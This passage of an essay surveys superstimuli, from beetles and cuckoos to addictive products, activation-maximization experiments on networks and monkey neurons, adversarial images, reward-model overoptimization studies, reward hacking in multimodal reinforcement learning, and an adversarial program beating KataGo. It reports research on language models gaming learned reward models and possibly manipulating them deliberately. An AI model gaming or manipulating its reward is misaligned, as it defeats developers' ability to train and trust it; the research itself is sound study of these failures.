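Robertson and Blumstein found 43 studies, covering 100 species, that documented both a preference and the harm it caused. Just over half of the species are threatened, compared with 12 percent of all birds and 20 percent of all mammals. But Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that biologists may find more ecological traps among rare animals because they study rare animals more. The evidence that traps make populations collapse also comes almost entirely from simulations. In the conference abstract *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation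 of existing evidence*, Robertson warned that much of the literature cited in support of such traps "may be weak at best".

The bottles are still an exception to the claim that passive responders face little risk. In the earlier calculation, a responder was safe because only one input in a million was a fake. The brewer had by chance designed a bottle that fooled male beetles, and it kept making that bottle. Drivers threw the empties out of their windows, so fakes were common for beetles beside those roads. When people copy an accidental fake often enough, a responder may be in as much danger as if someone had searched for the fake.

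### Lamps, lures and cuckoos

Nobody compared bottles to see which ones held beetles longest, and nobody lost anything when the bottles stopped trapping them. By contrast, people have caught insects with lights since Roman times and have tried to make these traps more efficient, which means looking for whatever draws a stronger response. Chemists have also made artificial scents that are supernormally attractive to moths looking for a mate.

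The same kind of search can protect insects when the goal is a weak response rather than a strong one. *Mitigating the impacts of street lighting on biodiversity and ecosystem functioning* reviews work by Longcore and colleagues, who started from data on how strongly various species respond to each wavelength of light. They used the data to predict which settings of an adjustable LED would attract fewer insects, and the settings they chose did attract significantly fewer.

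Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise the cuckoo chick instead of their own. Cuckoo chicks whose begging brings more food are more likely to survive and pass on their traits. Over many generations, this selection has much the same effect as trying out different calls to see which works best, although no cuckoo does that. Ross-Smith's thesis describes the result as a chick whose large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do, but it also cites a study that casts doubt on this.

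Unlike the beetles, the hosts can evolve defences against what is fooling them. A host that recognizes a parasite keeps its own brood, so selection favours hosts that can detect parasites. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, describes a mathematical model in which a parasite's signals must stay below a certain intensity, or hosts could use them to identify it. The most successful fake in that model is not the most intense one, so superstimuli need not always be bigger, redder and louder. A search against a suspicious responder will favour fakes that look normal enough to pass.

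Hosts have time to develop such defences because cuckoos change slowly too. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Etcoff (2017) contrasts this with people, who exaggerate signals deliberately and immediately, for example with makeup or retouched photographs. A company can replace a product within months, but its customers' inborn tastes cannot change nearly that fast.

### Competing for customers

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay explains how a market could push a product past the point where it harms the people who buy it. The main example is an online game with a monthly fee. Yudkowsky suggests that a game 5 percent more addictive than its rival might win half of the rival's customers. Its maker could therefore have reason to keep making it more addictive even after some players lose their jobs and can't pay the fee.

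Suppose two companies have 50 players each. One makes its game 5 percent more addictive and takes 25 players from the other, but 2 percent of its players then ruin their lives and stop paying. It still comes out well ahead, with 73 or 74 players instead of 50. The rival then does the same, and the companies are back to equal shares of a slightly smaller market. After ten such rounds, both games are about 63 percent more addictive, 18 percent of all players have dropped out, and neither company has gained anything. A company without rivals would have had no reason to make its game more addictive, because it would only have lost players.

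The example assumes that a more addictive game brings in no new players and earns no more from each one. If it did either, a monopolist would also have an incentive to make the game more addictive. Yudkowsky's figures are only illustrative. If customers are less fickle than he assumes, the gain from each step is smaller and the race ends sooner. The argument does establish that harm to customers need not stop the race, as long as a company loses fewer customers through harm than it gains from its rival.

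Food companies search for the recipes that people like best. Part of this is finding the bliss point, the amount of sugar at which people like a product most. In *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (2013), the journalist Michael Moss described how the consultant Howard Moskowitz looked for it in a new flavour of Dr Pepper, using 61 formulas and 3,904 tastings. Comparing 61 options is only modest selection pressure, though a product that stays on the shelves has also survived competition with many others. As sugar increases, people's liking for a product rises to a peak and then falls, much as the gull chicks' pecking did with thicker rods, so a company searching for the peak has no reason to add sugar beyond it.

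Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) measured how ultra-processed food, which consists largely of industrial ingredients, affects how much people eat and weigh. Twenty adults stayed in a research hospital and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained roughly 0.9 kilograms, while on the minimally processed diet they lost about the same amount.

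The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which makes the trial weaker support for the superstimulus account than it first appears. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals contained more calories per gram, so people may overeat such food for reasons other than its taste. A company that selects recipes by sales would favour any feature that makes people buy and eat more, whether or not they notice or enjoy it. But the trial didn't compare the same food before and after a company had optimized it, so we can't use it to determine how much of the overeating is due to the optimization.

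A longer trial by Dicken and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect. Fifty-five adults in England were assigned to eight weeks on each kind of diet, and this time both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2 percent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. So ultra-processed food evidently doesn't have to make people gain weight if someone chooses it with nutrition in mind, which fits Yudkowsky's point that companies have little incentive to make food healthy.

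Online services can run such searches faster than food companies can because they can measure what each user does next. Chatbots that companies train on user approval are another market case. In *Machine Love* (2023), the AI researcher Joel Lehman uses a small simulated world to illustrate how such searches separate what people use from what they need. An agent in the simulation has five needs, from shelter up to self-actualization, and attends to the lowest unmet one. For each need, it goes to the most attractive place it knows and stays until it has had enough. In one version of the world, attractive places also satisfy needs quickly. In the other, Lehman adds places that are especially attractive to an agent that needs to belong but satisfy that need slowly.

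An agent will stay at least three times as long at a place that satisfies a need at a third of the normal rate. A designer who measured only time spent there would consider this a great improvement, but the agent would have less time for esteem and self-actualization. Lehman built this trade-off into the simulation's rules, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that real services work this way.

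### Whether people can see it coming

People are less helpless than beetles because they can foresee a temptation and arrange their lives to avoid it. In response to the candy bar example in Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter said that someone who finds candy bars too tempting can choose a workplace without a vending machine. Another had never bought the online game *World of Warcraft* because it seemed likely to be addictive. If enough people behave like this, a company that makes its product too tempting will lose customers, and the race should stop before it does much damage.

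The first commenter added that, according to the economic models, giving people ways to control themselves is enough unless they underestimate their problem. A critic replied that addiction therapies generally begin with patients admitting that they have underestimated it. That is some evidence that people do underestimate their problem, but people who need therapy are not a fair sample of those who buy chocolate.

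*Digital Addiction*, a randomized experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), supports both sides, because foresight helped but much of the excess use remained. Smartphone users who could limit their own future screen time cut their use substantially, which suggests that many knew they would want protection from themselves. But they were only partly aware of how weak their self-control would be, and the paper estimates that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

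Yudkowsky objected instead that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. This theory was respectable in 2007 but has held up badly. Hagger and colleagues found almost no such effect when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in 2016. The weaker claim that resisting has some downside doesn't depend on the theory. Somebody who has to walk past an ice cream shop every day may find resisting unpleasant without running out of mental energy.

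Companies can also adapt to their customers' caution. Once people have learned to avoid candy bars, a company may do better with a cereal bar that contains nearly as much sugar but doesn't look like candy. The search is then for a product that is both tempting and hard to recognize as a temptation, much as the model of brood parasites favours signals that hosts don't find suspicious. Customers' foresight makes this search harder, since fewer products will pass, but it works best against dangers that people already have a name for.

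### When searching makes the difference

These cases cannot show how often superstimuli do harm. Biologists write papers about the bottle that attracts beetles, not the thousands of other objects that beetles ignore. People also discuss candy and addictive games far more than the many products that are merely better than what came before. Estimating a rate would require a list of new objects or products chosen without regard to whether they did harm, and very little research starts from such a list.

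The severity of the harm does not depend much on whether anyone was searching for the stimulus that caused it. A beetle that dies in the sun trying to mate with a bottle leaves no offspring, and a dragonfly that lays its eggs on oil loses them and often dies. Hall's volunteers, by contrast, gained less than a kilogram in two weeks on an ultra-processed diet. Some of the worst outcomes in this collection are pure accidents, partly because insects have few other ways to recognize a mate or a pond and little ability to notice a mistake.

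A search makes a clearer difference to how long the harm lasts. The brewer lost nothing by leaving the bumps off its bottles. The maker of the fence insulators stopped using red paint when it learned about the hummingbirds. Robertson and Blumstein report that a white grid on a solar panel stops it from attracting water insects. These fixes were easy because nobody had wanted to attract the animals. But a cuckoo whose chicks no longer fool one host is under pressure to produce chicks that do, and a company whose customers have grown wary of one product has a strong reason to offer another. Harm can also persist without a search, as when street lights keep harming moths because people want the light for unrelated reasons.

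On this evidence, superstimuli can do severe harm without search. The main thing search adds is that someone who profits from the response will replace a fake that has stopped working. This claim is narrower than the original thesis, and it rests on an informal comparison between cuckoos and beer bottles, which differ in many other ways.

In all of these cases, the searcher and the responder are also different parties, and the searcher doesn't bear the harm. The candy company's customers gain weight, and the cuckoo's host loses its brood. Even Hall's volunteers decided only how much to eat and did not design the meals. These cases therefore leave open what happens when an agent searches for whatever best satisfies its own care concept.

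## Experiments that search for the input a brain or network responds to most

In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately search for a superstimulus, which nobody did in the case of the beer bottle. They usually look for the image that gets the strongest response from one artificial neuron, one brain cell or one region of a brain. They call this method activation maximization.

*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes how to search for the image that a photo-labeling neural network responds to most. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, and the network computes the probability that it shows, for example, a fox. Software then calculates the gradient, which is how much slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower that probability. It changes all the pixels a little in the directions that raise the probability and repeats the procedure, often hundreds or thousands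 of times. Developers use almost the same calculation to train the network, except that they adjust its internal weights instead of the image.

Researchers can't calculate a gradient for a living brain because they don't know the strength of all its connections. One alternative is to show a batch of images, measure the response to each, combine and randomly alter the images that drew the strongest responses to make a new batch, and repeat. Another is to fit an artificial network to the brain's responses and follow that network's gradient.

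The result also depends on which images the search can reach. If it can set each pixel freely, it may end on static that no camera would record. Many researchers therefore use a generative model, a network that has learned from photographs to turn a list of numbers into a picture. The search then changes the numbers, so every candidate looks at least a little like a photograph.

### One search against a million photographs

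*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) reports tests of XDream, a trial-and-selection method, on artificial neurons in networks that label photographs. XDream represents each picture by a code, a list of numbers that a generative model turns into the picture. Each round produces 20 pictures, and the codes whose pictures get stronger responses are more likely to become parents of the next round's codes. Each new code takes about half its numbers from each of two parents, and then half of its numbers change at random. A full run has 500 rounds, so the artificial neuron responds to 10,000 pictures.

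Xiao and Kreiman call an image a super stimulus if it gets a stronger response than all 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. *XDream* (2020), the journal version of the study, gives the scores for a unit that detects goldfish. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs scored 30.67, and the best in the whole collection, a photograph of a goldfish, scored 40.55. The image XDream generated scored 72.42, nearly 80 percent more than the best photograph.

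The random sample reached a score of 31 with 10,000 pictures, while the XDream run reached 72 with the same number. The number of options compared therefore badly understates the selection pressure of a search in which each round builds on the last. Going from 10,000 photographs to 1.4 million raised the best score by only about 10. Xiao and Kreiman found that the best score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. At that rate, reaching 72 would take more than ten trillion photographs, if any photograph can reach it.

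They tested about 100 units at each of four depths in seven networks, and XDream found super stimuli for the vast majority. Most of the exceptions were at the earliest depth of two networks, where XDream's images were not reliably better than the best of 10,000 random photographs. XDream's images beat the photographs by more late in the networks than at the earliest depth. Late units respond to more complicated combinations of features, so that complexity alone did not prevent them from having super stimuli.

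The earlier assumption that fakes outscore genuine instances mostly holds for single units, at least in the sense that some artificial image outscores every available photograph. In most of these networks, those photographs include the training images.

### Recordings from monkeys

The method also works on living brains. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream on six monkeys with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places. Each experiment targeted a single neuron or a small cluster and began with 40 random textures. After each round, the computer kept the ten best codes unchanged and bred thirty new ones. A run lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen.

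Responses to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The best evolved image drew a clearly stronger response than the best natural one in 24 experiments and a clearly weaker response in one, while the other 21 showed no statistically clear difference. XDream succeeded more often with artificial units, even though they were tested on more than a million natural pictures and the monkeys saw at most a few thousand. However, neurons are noisy, and an experimenter has only a few hours to test them.

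One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker, who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown, than to any image the search produced. The image evolved for that site looked somewhat like the worker. A natural object seems able to come close to being a neuron's strongest stimulus when the animal has seen it often enough, although the evidence here comes from only one site.

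Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the evolved images were related to what the neurons normally respond to. They used an artificial network to find natural pictures that were similar to an evolved image, moderately similar or very different, and recorded the same neurons' responses to all of them. Of the three groups, the similar pictures produced the strongest responses, and the evolved images produced even stronger ones. The search had therefore exaggerated features the neurons already responded to, much as the striped rod did for gull chicks, rather than finding an unrelated glitch.

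Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, searched a model of the neurons instead. They recorded responses to 640 naturalistic images in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in two monkeys, and fitted an artificial network to those responses. They then followed the network's gradient for 700 steps to make five images for each recording site, and showed these to the monkeys on a later day. At 41 of 62 sites, at least one of the five images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 had.

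The full study, *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), had similar results. According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells*, the synthetic images produced a stronger response than any picture of a real-world object at 40 of 59 sites, and neurons generally fired 39 percent more than their maximum for real-world images.

MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the model was nearly 90 percent accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 percent accurate for the synthetic images it had helped to make. This drop is expected under extremal Goodhart, since the search had left the range on which the researchers fitted the model. Yet the images still worked at most sites, so searching hard with a flawed proxy does not always ruin the result, as the milder cases in the mathematics also suggest.

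In the 2018 experiments, Bashivan and colleagues also tried to excite one site while keeping all the other recorded sites at their baseline. They pushed the target past its natural maximum at only 19 of 62 sites, compared with 41 when they ignored the neighbours. For about a third of the sites, the procedure could not find an image that worked even in the model. This is weak evidence that a rich concept, one that requires many conditions at once, might be harder to push past its natural maximum than a single cue. The extra conditions here, however, were about which neurons stay quiet, not what the picture shows.

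### Responses that a model predicts

TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts activity across the human cortex as measured by functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used gradients to search for images that would raise the predicted activity of one region relative to the rest of the cortex. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

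On the model's scale, where zero is average activity, random noise scored −0.020 for this region, a drawing of a face 0.039 and a photograph of a face 0.080. The optimized image scored 0.339, about four times as much as the photograph. But Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, and the best of a million photographs would probably have scored higher. The ratio also depends on the zero point, and is about 3.6 when measured from the score for noise.

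The study did not show the optimized image to anyone in a scanner. The image may strongly activate a real face area, or its high predicted response may result from an error in TRIBE v2 or in the video model that supplies its input. Bashivan's experiments show that optimized images can drive real neurons, but also that models predict the responses to these images less accurately. Without a recording, nobody can say how much of the predicted fourfold increase would occur in a real brain.

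Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, went further by scanning people. Their search changes an image's representation inside a model trained on both pictures and language, and an image generator turns the result into a picture. A second model of the same person's brain, not used in the search, then predicts the response to that picture. This guards against the optimizer's curse, as long as the two models don't make the same errors. For most people and brain regions, the second model predicted stronger responses to the optimized images than to the best natural photographs.

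The scanner test targeted the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Chen and colleagues began with 65 photographs that were expected to have almost no effect on it and optimized them to raise its activity. Many of the resulting images showed smiling or open-mouthed faces. Six new participants viewed the optimized images, the originals, and the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000. The optimized images produced clearly higher amygdala activity than the originals, but not higher than the 65 selected photographs.

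In the only one of these studies that recorded human brain responses, the search produced a strong stimulus but not a superstimulus. But to keep the images varied, Chen and colleagues stopped each search once the predicted response had made 95 percent of its total change. The search also relied on models of eight other people, whose responses may have differed from those of the six people scanned. A search tailored to one person and run to the end might produce a stronger response.

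### What the winning images look like

Some of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved resemble something recognizable, though none of these could pass for a photograph. The image evolved for a neuron that responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos shows a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish one with dark spots. The image for another site shows a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a lighter patch below, which suggests a monkey's face. Images for other sites show a small black square, or something black with orange beneath it.

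This is partly because of the generator. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches on the same neurons at the same time. One used the older generator, which tends to produce textures and fragments, and the other used a generator that produces realistic pictures of whole objects. The table shows how many searches clearly raised the firing rate at three stages of the visual system.

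| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (later) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

For one site in the later area, one generator produced a brown curved surface and the other produced a birdlike creature on grass. Both images got about the same response, apparently because the bird's neck has the same curve. The rest of the picture had little effect on the neuron's response, so the generator filled it in. A researcher who saw only the bird might easily conclude that the neuron responds specifically to birds.

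Where both searches succeeded, restricting the search to realistic objects lowered the final response by about 13 percent in V4 and by almost nothing in the later area. This is encouraging for designs such as the quantilizer, which limit a search to familiar options, because it shows that a high score does not always require the strangest candidates. In artificial networks, however, the texture generator produced stronger responses at every depth, even at the output, where each unit stands for a kind of object. Results from artificial units may therefore exaggerate how strange the strongest stimuli for a brain would be, and results from monkeys may understate how strange they would be for an AI.

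Bladon and Bent avoided generators, because a generator trained on photographs might draw a face whether or not a face increased the face area's response. Without one, all five of their searches for the face area still produced eyes, noses or mouths. When they allowed colour, the search added a fine pink and teal texture over the face, and the score rose only from 0.339 to 0.343. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest score. The last bit of optimization here seems to have increased activity very little while making the image look less like a face.

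### Training a classifier to resist small changes

An ordinary classifier can react strongly to tiny pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person, which is why researchers could alter a photograph of a gorilla so that the classifier labeled it a school bus. A search that can change any pixel freely tends to find these patterns, because they raise the score with very little change to the image. Developers can train a classifier to resist them by repeatedly altering each training photograph slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and training the network to give the right label anyway. The result is called a robust classifier.

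Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate images, and Evans reproduces the ones with the highest scores for "dog", "bird" and "insect". The images look reasonably like those animals. Evans finds this surprising because the network had learned only to tell categories apart. A network could tell zebras from horses, for example, by detecting stripes, without learning anything about legs or heads.

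These searches had the advantage of starting from blurry random images, with colours and patterns based on statistics of real photographs, rather than from plain noise. But the training still seems to make a large difference. If small patterns no longer change the score much, the search has to make larger changes, and most of those that raise the score for "dog" apparently make the picture look more like a dog.

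Robust training uses the same photographs and labels as ordinary training, so it gives the network no additional facts about dogs, but it trains the network not to rely on fragile features. It could therefore make a concept safer to search against without making it richer. Enriching a concept could also leave it with fragile features. Separate experiments test whether larger networks, which usually contain more knowledge, are also harder to fool.

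### Searching for images that change what people see

People have a much richer concept of a dog than any of these classifiers, and until recently most researchers assumed that small changes to a picture could not make people see a different kind of object. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) by using artificial networks to search for small changes that would move a picture into another category, then showing the altered pictures to people.

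Changes from ordinary networks had no strong effect on people, but changes from robust networks strongly and reliably shifted them towards the category the researchers had chosen. Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images wormholes, because a small change in pixels leads to a very different perception. They regard their results as a lower bound, since the networks are imperfect models of human vision and probably miss some wormholes. They leave open whether every picture has wormholes and whether these lead to every category.

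Robust training makes a network rely on more of the features that people rely on. The images the network responds to most therefore look more sensible to people, but the network also becomes a better tool for finding images that manipulate people. People don't share most of an ordinary network's errors, so images optimized to exploit a robust network are more likely to affect them too.

It is less clear that the people were mistaken. If someone changes a picture of a dog until it looks like a cat, "cat" may well be a fair description of the new picture, and there was no real animal for viewers to misidentify. The experiment shows that a search can find images that change how people categorize what they see. But a father's concept of his daughter covers far more than her appearance, and nobody in this study searched for something that would satisfy all of it.

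### Strong responses and preferences

The monkeys and people in these studies did not choose what they saw. The experimenters gave Bashivan's monkeys water for looking at a dot while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The electrodes measured how fast the cells fired, not whether a monkey wanted to see a picture again or preferred it to a real object. Tinbergen's chicks pecked at the rod, but a V4 neuron can probably fire 39 percent above its usual maximum without changing anything the monkey does.

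As with candy and cuckoos, someone other than the responder did the searching. A monkey could not see the scores, could influence the next picture only through the neuron under study, and had no reason to want that neuron to fire faster.

Artists may be the closest human example of people with both the access and the motive to search for what they themselves respond to most. Evans proposes that they work by a process similar to activation maximization, adjusting a picture until it strongly affects the human visual system, and the system they can test most easily is their own. This is a hypothesis about how people could make art without a special instinct for it, and the evidence comes mostly from artificial networks. If it is right, a portrait painter searches for marks that trigger face recognition more strongly than a real face would. A painter who succeeds may be delighted with the result,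 but still knows that it is a painting and cares more about the sitter.

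## Whether larger and richer models resist search better

In 2022, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, used pictures of faces to question whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image look like a human face, yet AI systems have learned from examples to generate portraits that pass for photographs. They presumably get some details slightly wrong, but the faces are still recognizably human. If an AI can learn human values about as well as it learns faces, the remaining errors might do equally little damage.

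Nate Soares objected that these systems draw good faces because nobody asks them for the most face-like thing possible. That image might be as strange as the most cat-like picture in Carlsmith's example. An AI that chose among plans by how well they satisfied its concept of care would be looking for a plan that scores high, not a typical example of care.

Defenders of the analogy replied that a face generator does have a most typical face, at the centre of the range it has learned, and that this face looks ordinary. That is true, but a scorer may rate a different face highest.

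### Sampling and maximizing

Suppose an image generator draws an ordinary face 900 times in 1,000, a blurred face 99 times and a cluster of eyes once. A scorer that has learned to recognize faces gives the ordinary faces 0.90, the blurred ones 0.60 and the cluster of eyes 0.99. Sampling means taking whatever the generator draws, while maximizing means taking the highest-scoring picture it could draw, which is always the cluster of eyes. Drawing several pictures and keeping the highest-scoring one is in between.

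| Pictures drawn | Chance of keeping an ordinary face | Chance of keeping the cluster of eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

With the same generator and scorer, a little selection helps by removing the blurred faces, but much more selection ruins the result. Grace's observation concerns the top row of the table, and Soares's objection concerns the bottom row.

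Searching for the most probable output also differs from sampling. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but tossing the coin 100 times will give around 60. Similarly, the most probable essay might be a single word, even if sampling usually produces longer ones.

Image generators often combine the two approaches. One part keeps the picture realistic while a scorer pulls it towards what the user asked for, and keeping it realistic protects it from the scorer's errors. This works well for faces, which are common in photographs. It may work less well for an agent planning a future unlike anything in its training data, because keeping to typical plans rules out unusual good ones as well as unusual bad ones. The quantilizer has the same limitation.

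Grace's example involves more search than it seems to. Many face generators of the time, including the one behind This Person Does Not Exist, were trained alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learned to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real. So the generator's training was a search for images that satisfied a learned concept of a face. The search produced convincing faces largely because the discriminator kept training on the generator's latest images. If the discriminator had stopped learning halfway, the generator would probably have learned to exploit the discriminator's errors and produced stranger images.

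A richer concept could help against search in three ways that are easy to confuse. It might let an agent search harder before the results get worse, or it might prevent any amount of search from doing harm. It might also help only while someone keeps correcting the concept on the inputs that the search finds, as happened with the discriminator.

### Optimizing language models against a learned scorer

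Developers usually train reward models on people's comparisons of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how hard one can optimize a language model for a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model for a small model's score and used the large one to check the results.

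The experiment used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is right. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The small reward model, which had 12 million parameters, scored the tornado far above the sponge, while the large one scored it well below. Results on single questions are erratic, though. The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the large model scored it slightly above the sponge.

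The true reward, averaged over many questions, rises and then falls as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the language model from where it started. The divergence is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the optimized model by its probability under the original one, then averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the optimized model produces. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent makes each remaining answer 100 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

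Write d for the square root of the divergence, and count the true reward from 0 for the original model. The curves that fitted the results were:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The number α reflects how much optimization helps at the start, and β reflects how strong the later decline is. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

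The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain falls back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

As the reward model gets larger, β falls smoothly under both methods, so the peak comes later and is higher. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Halving β moves the peak to d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, and doubles the gain there. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore make it safe to search far more options. But if the formula continues to hold, any β above zero still eventually leads to a decline.

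This is good evidence that a larger model moves the point of failure. It also casts doubt on the mildest explanation of the failure, that the errors are independent and normally distributed, because such errors would not make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, a problem called extremal Goodhart.

The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was nearly the same. Resistance to search seems to depend on how well the scorer has learned the concept rather than on the capability of the model producing the answers. The comparison covered only two sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues warned that a model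 able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow the same curves.

Another limitation is that the large reward model is also learned and belongs to the same family as the small ones. The experiment counts a bad answer as a success when both the small and the large model score it highly. The curves therefore measure how far a small model departs from a large one, and they could peak earlier if people judged the answers.

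### What has changed since 2022

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation, which are tiny by current standards. The basic pattern has held up in newer work, including on methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods with GPT-4 as the judge of true quality. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, as one would expect if a thin concept fails sooner because it rests on a few easy cues.

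Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. Let M be the number of comparisons behind a reward model and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. The true gain then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

While K is small, the amount of optimization limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the gain is limited by the information in the reward model, and optimizing harder risks making the result worse.

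In the proof of the upper limit, the logarithm comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the model, carry no information about any others, so no method can do better than choosing the best of those 2M. If the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best one grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. For best-of-n sampling, where K is close to log n, the number of answers worth comparing therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of judgments the scorer is based on.

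This result would be discouraging for a planner that compares billions of options, but the proof treats the answers as independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. A rich concept is supposed to avoid this problem, because someone who understands why one answer is good can recognize other good answers without judging each one separately.

The experiments are therefore more informative here than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the smaller models to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of a set of questions outside the training data. Although these models could generalize, the highest true gain still grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. Going from 600 to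 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only about 40 percent. The formula fitted well for all three sizes of reward model, and for the two smaller sizes it also fitted well when about a third of the comparisons were wrong. For the smallest model, however, a curve in plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

These results don't show whether a reward model a hundred times larger would generalize well enough to avoid this pattern. But they suggest that collecting more judgments of the same kind is an inefficient way to make a concept safe to search against.

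Larger language models also show less reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that handle pictures as well as text, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models and better rewards each reduced hacking, and each helped more when combined with the other. The lowest rate was still 11.9 percent, for the largest model with the better reward and clean training data. This study varied the size of the model being trained, whereas Gao's main experiments varied the size of the model that scored it. A more capable model may rely less on shortcuts because it is better at the intended task.

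Capability and robustness do not always rise together. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that pre-training on more data makes image classifiers harder to fool, but that classifiers built to resist attack do worse on ordinary pictures. If that trade-off holds more widely, the most capable system at any given time may not be the most robust one. The essay gave a 20 percent chance, which it described as a subjective estimate, that developers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society.

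### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, has played far more games than any person could and beats the best human players. It is therefore a good test of whether skill and experience are enough to make an evaluator hard to fool.

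Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned which moves worked by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. While planning, it could query KataGo's network for the move KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

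KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human player. The adversary, which plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs, won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting.

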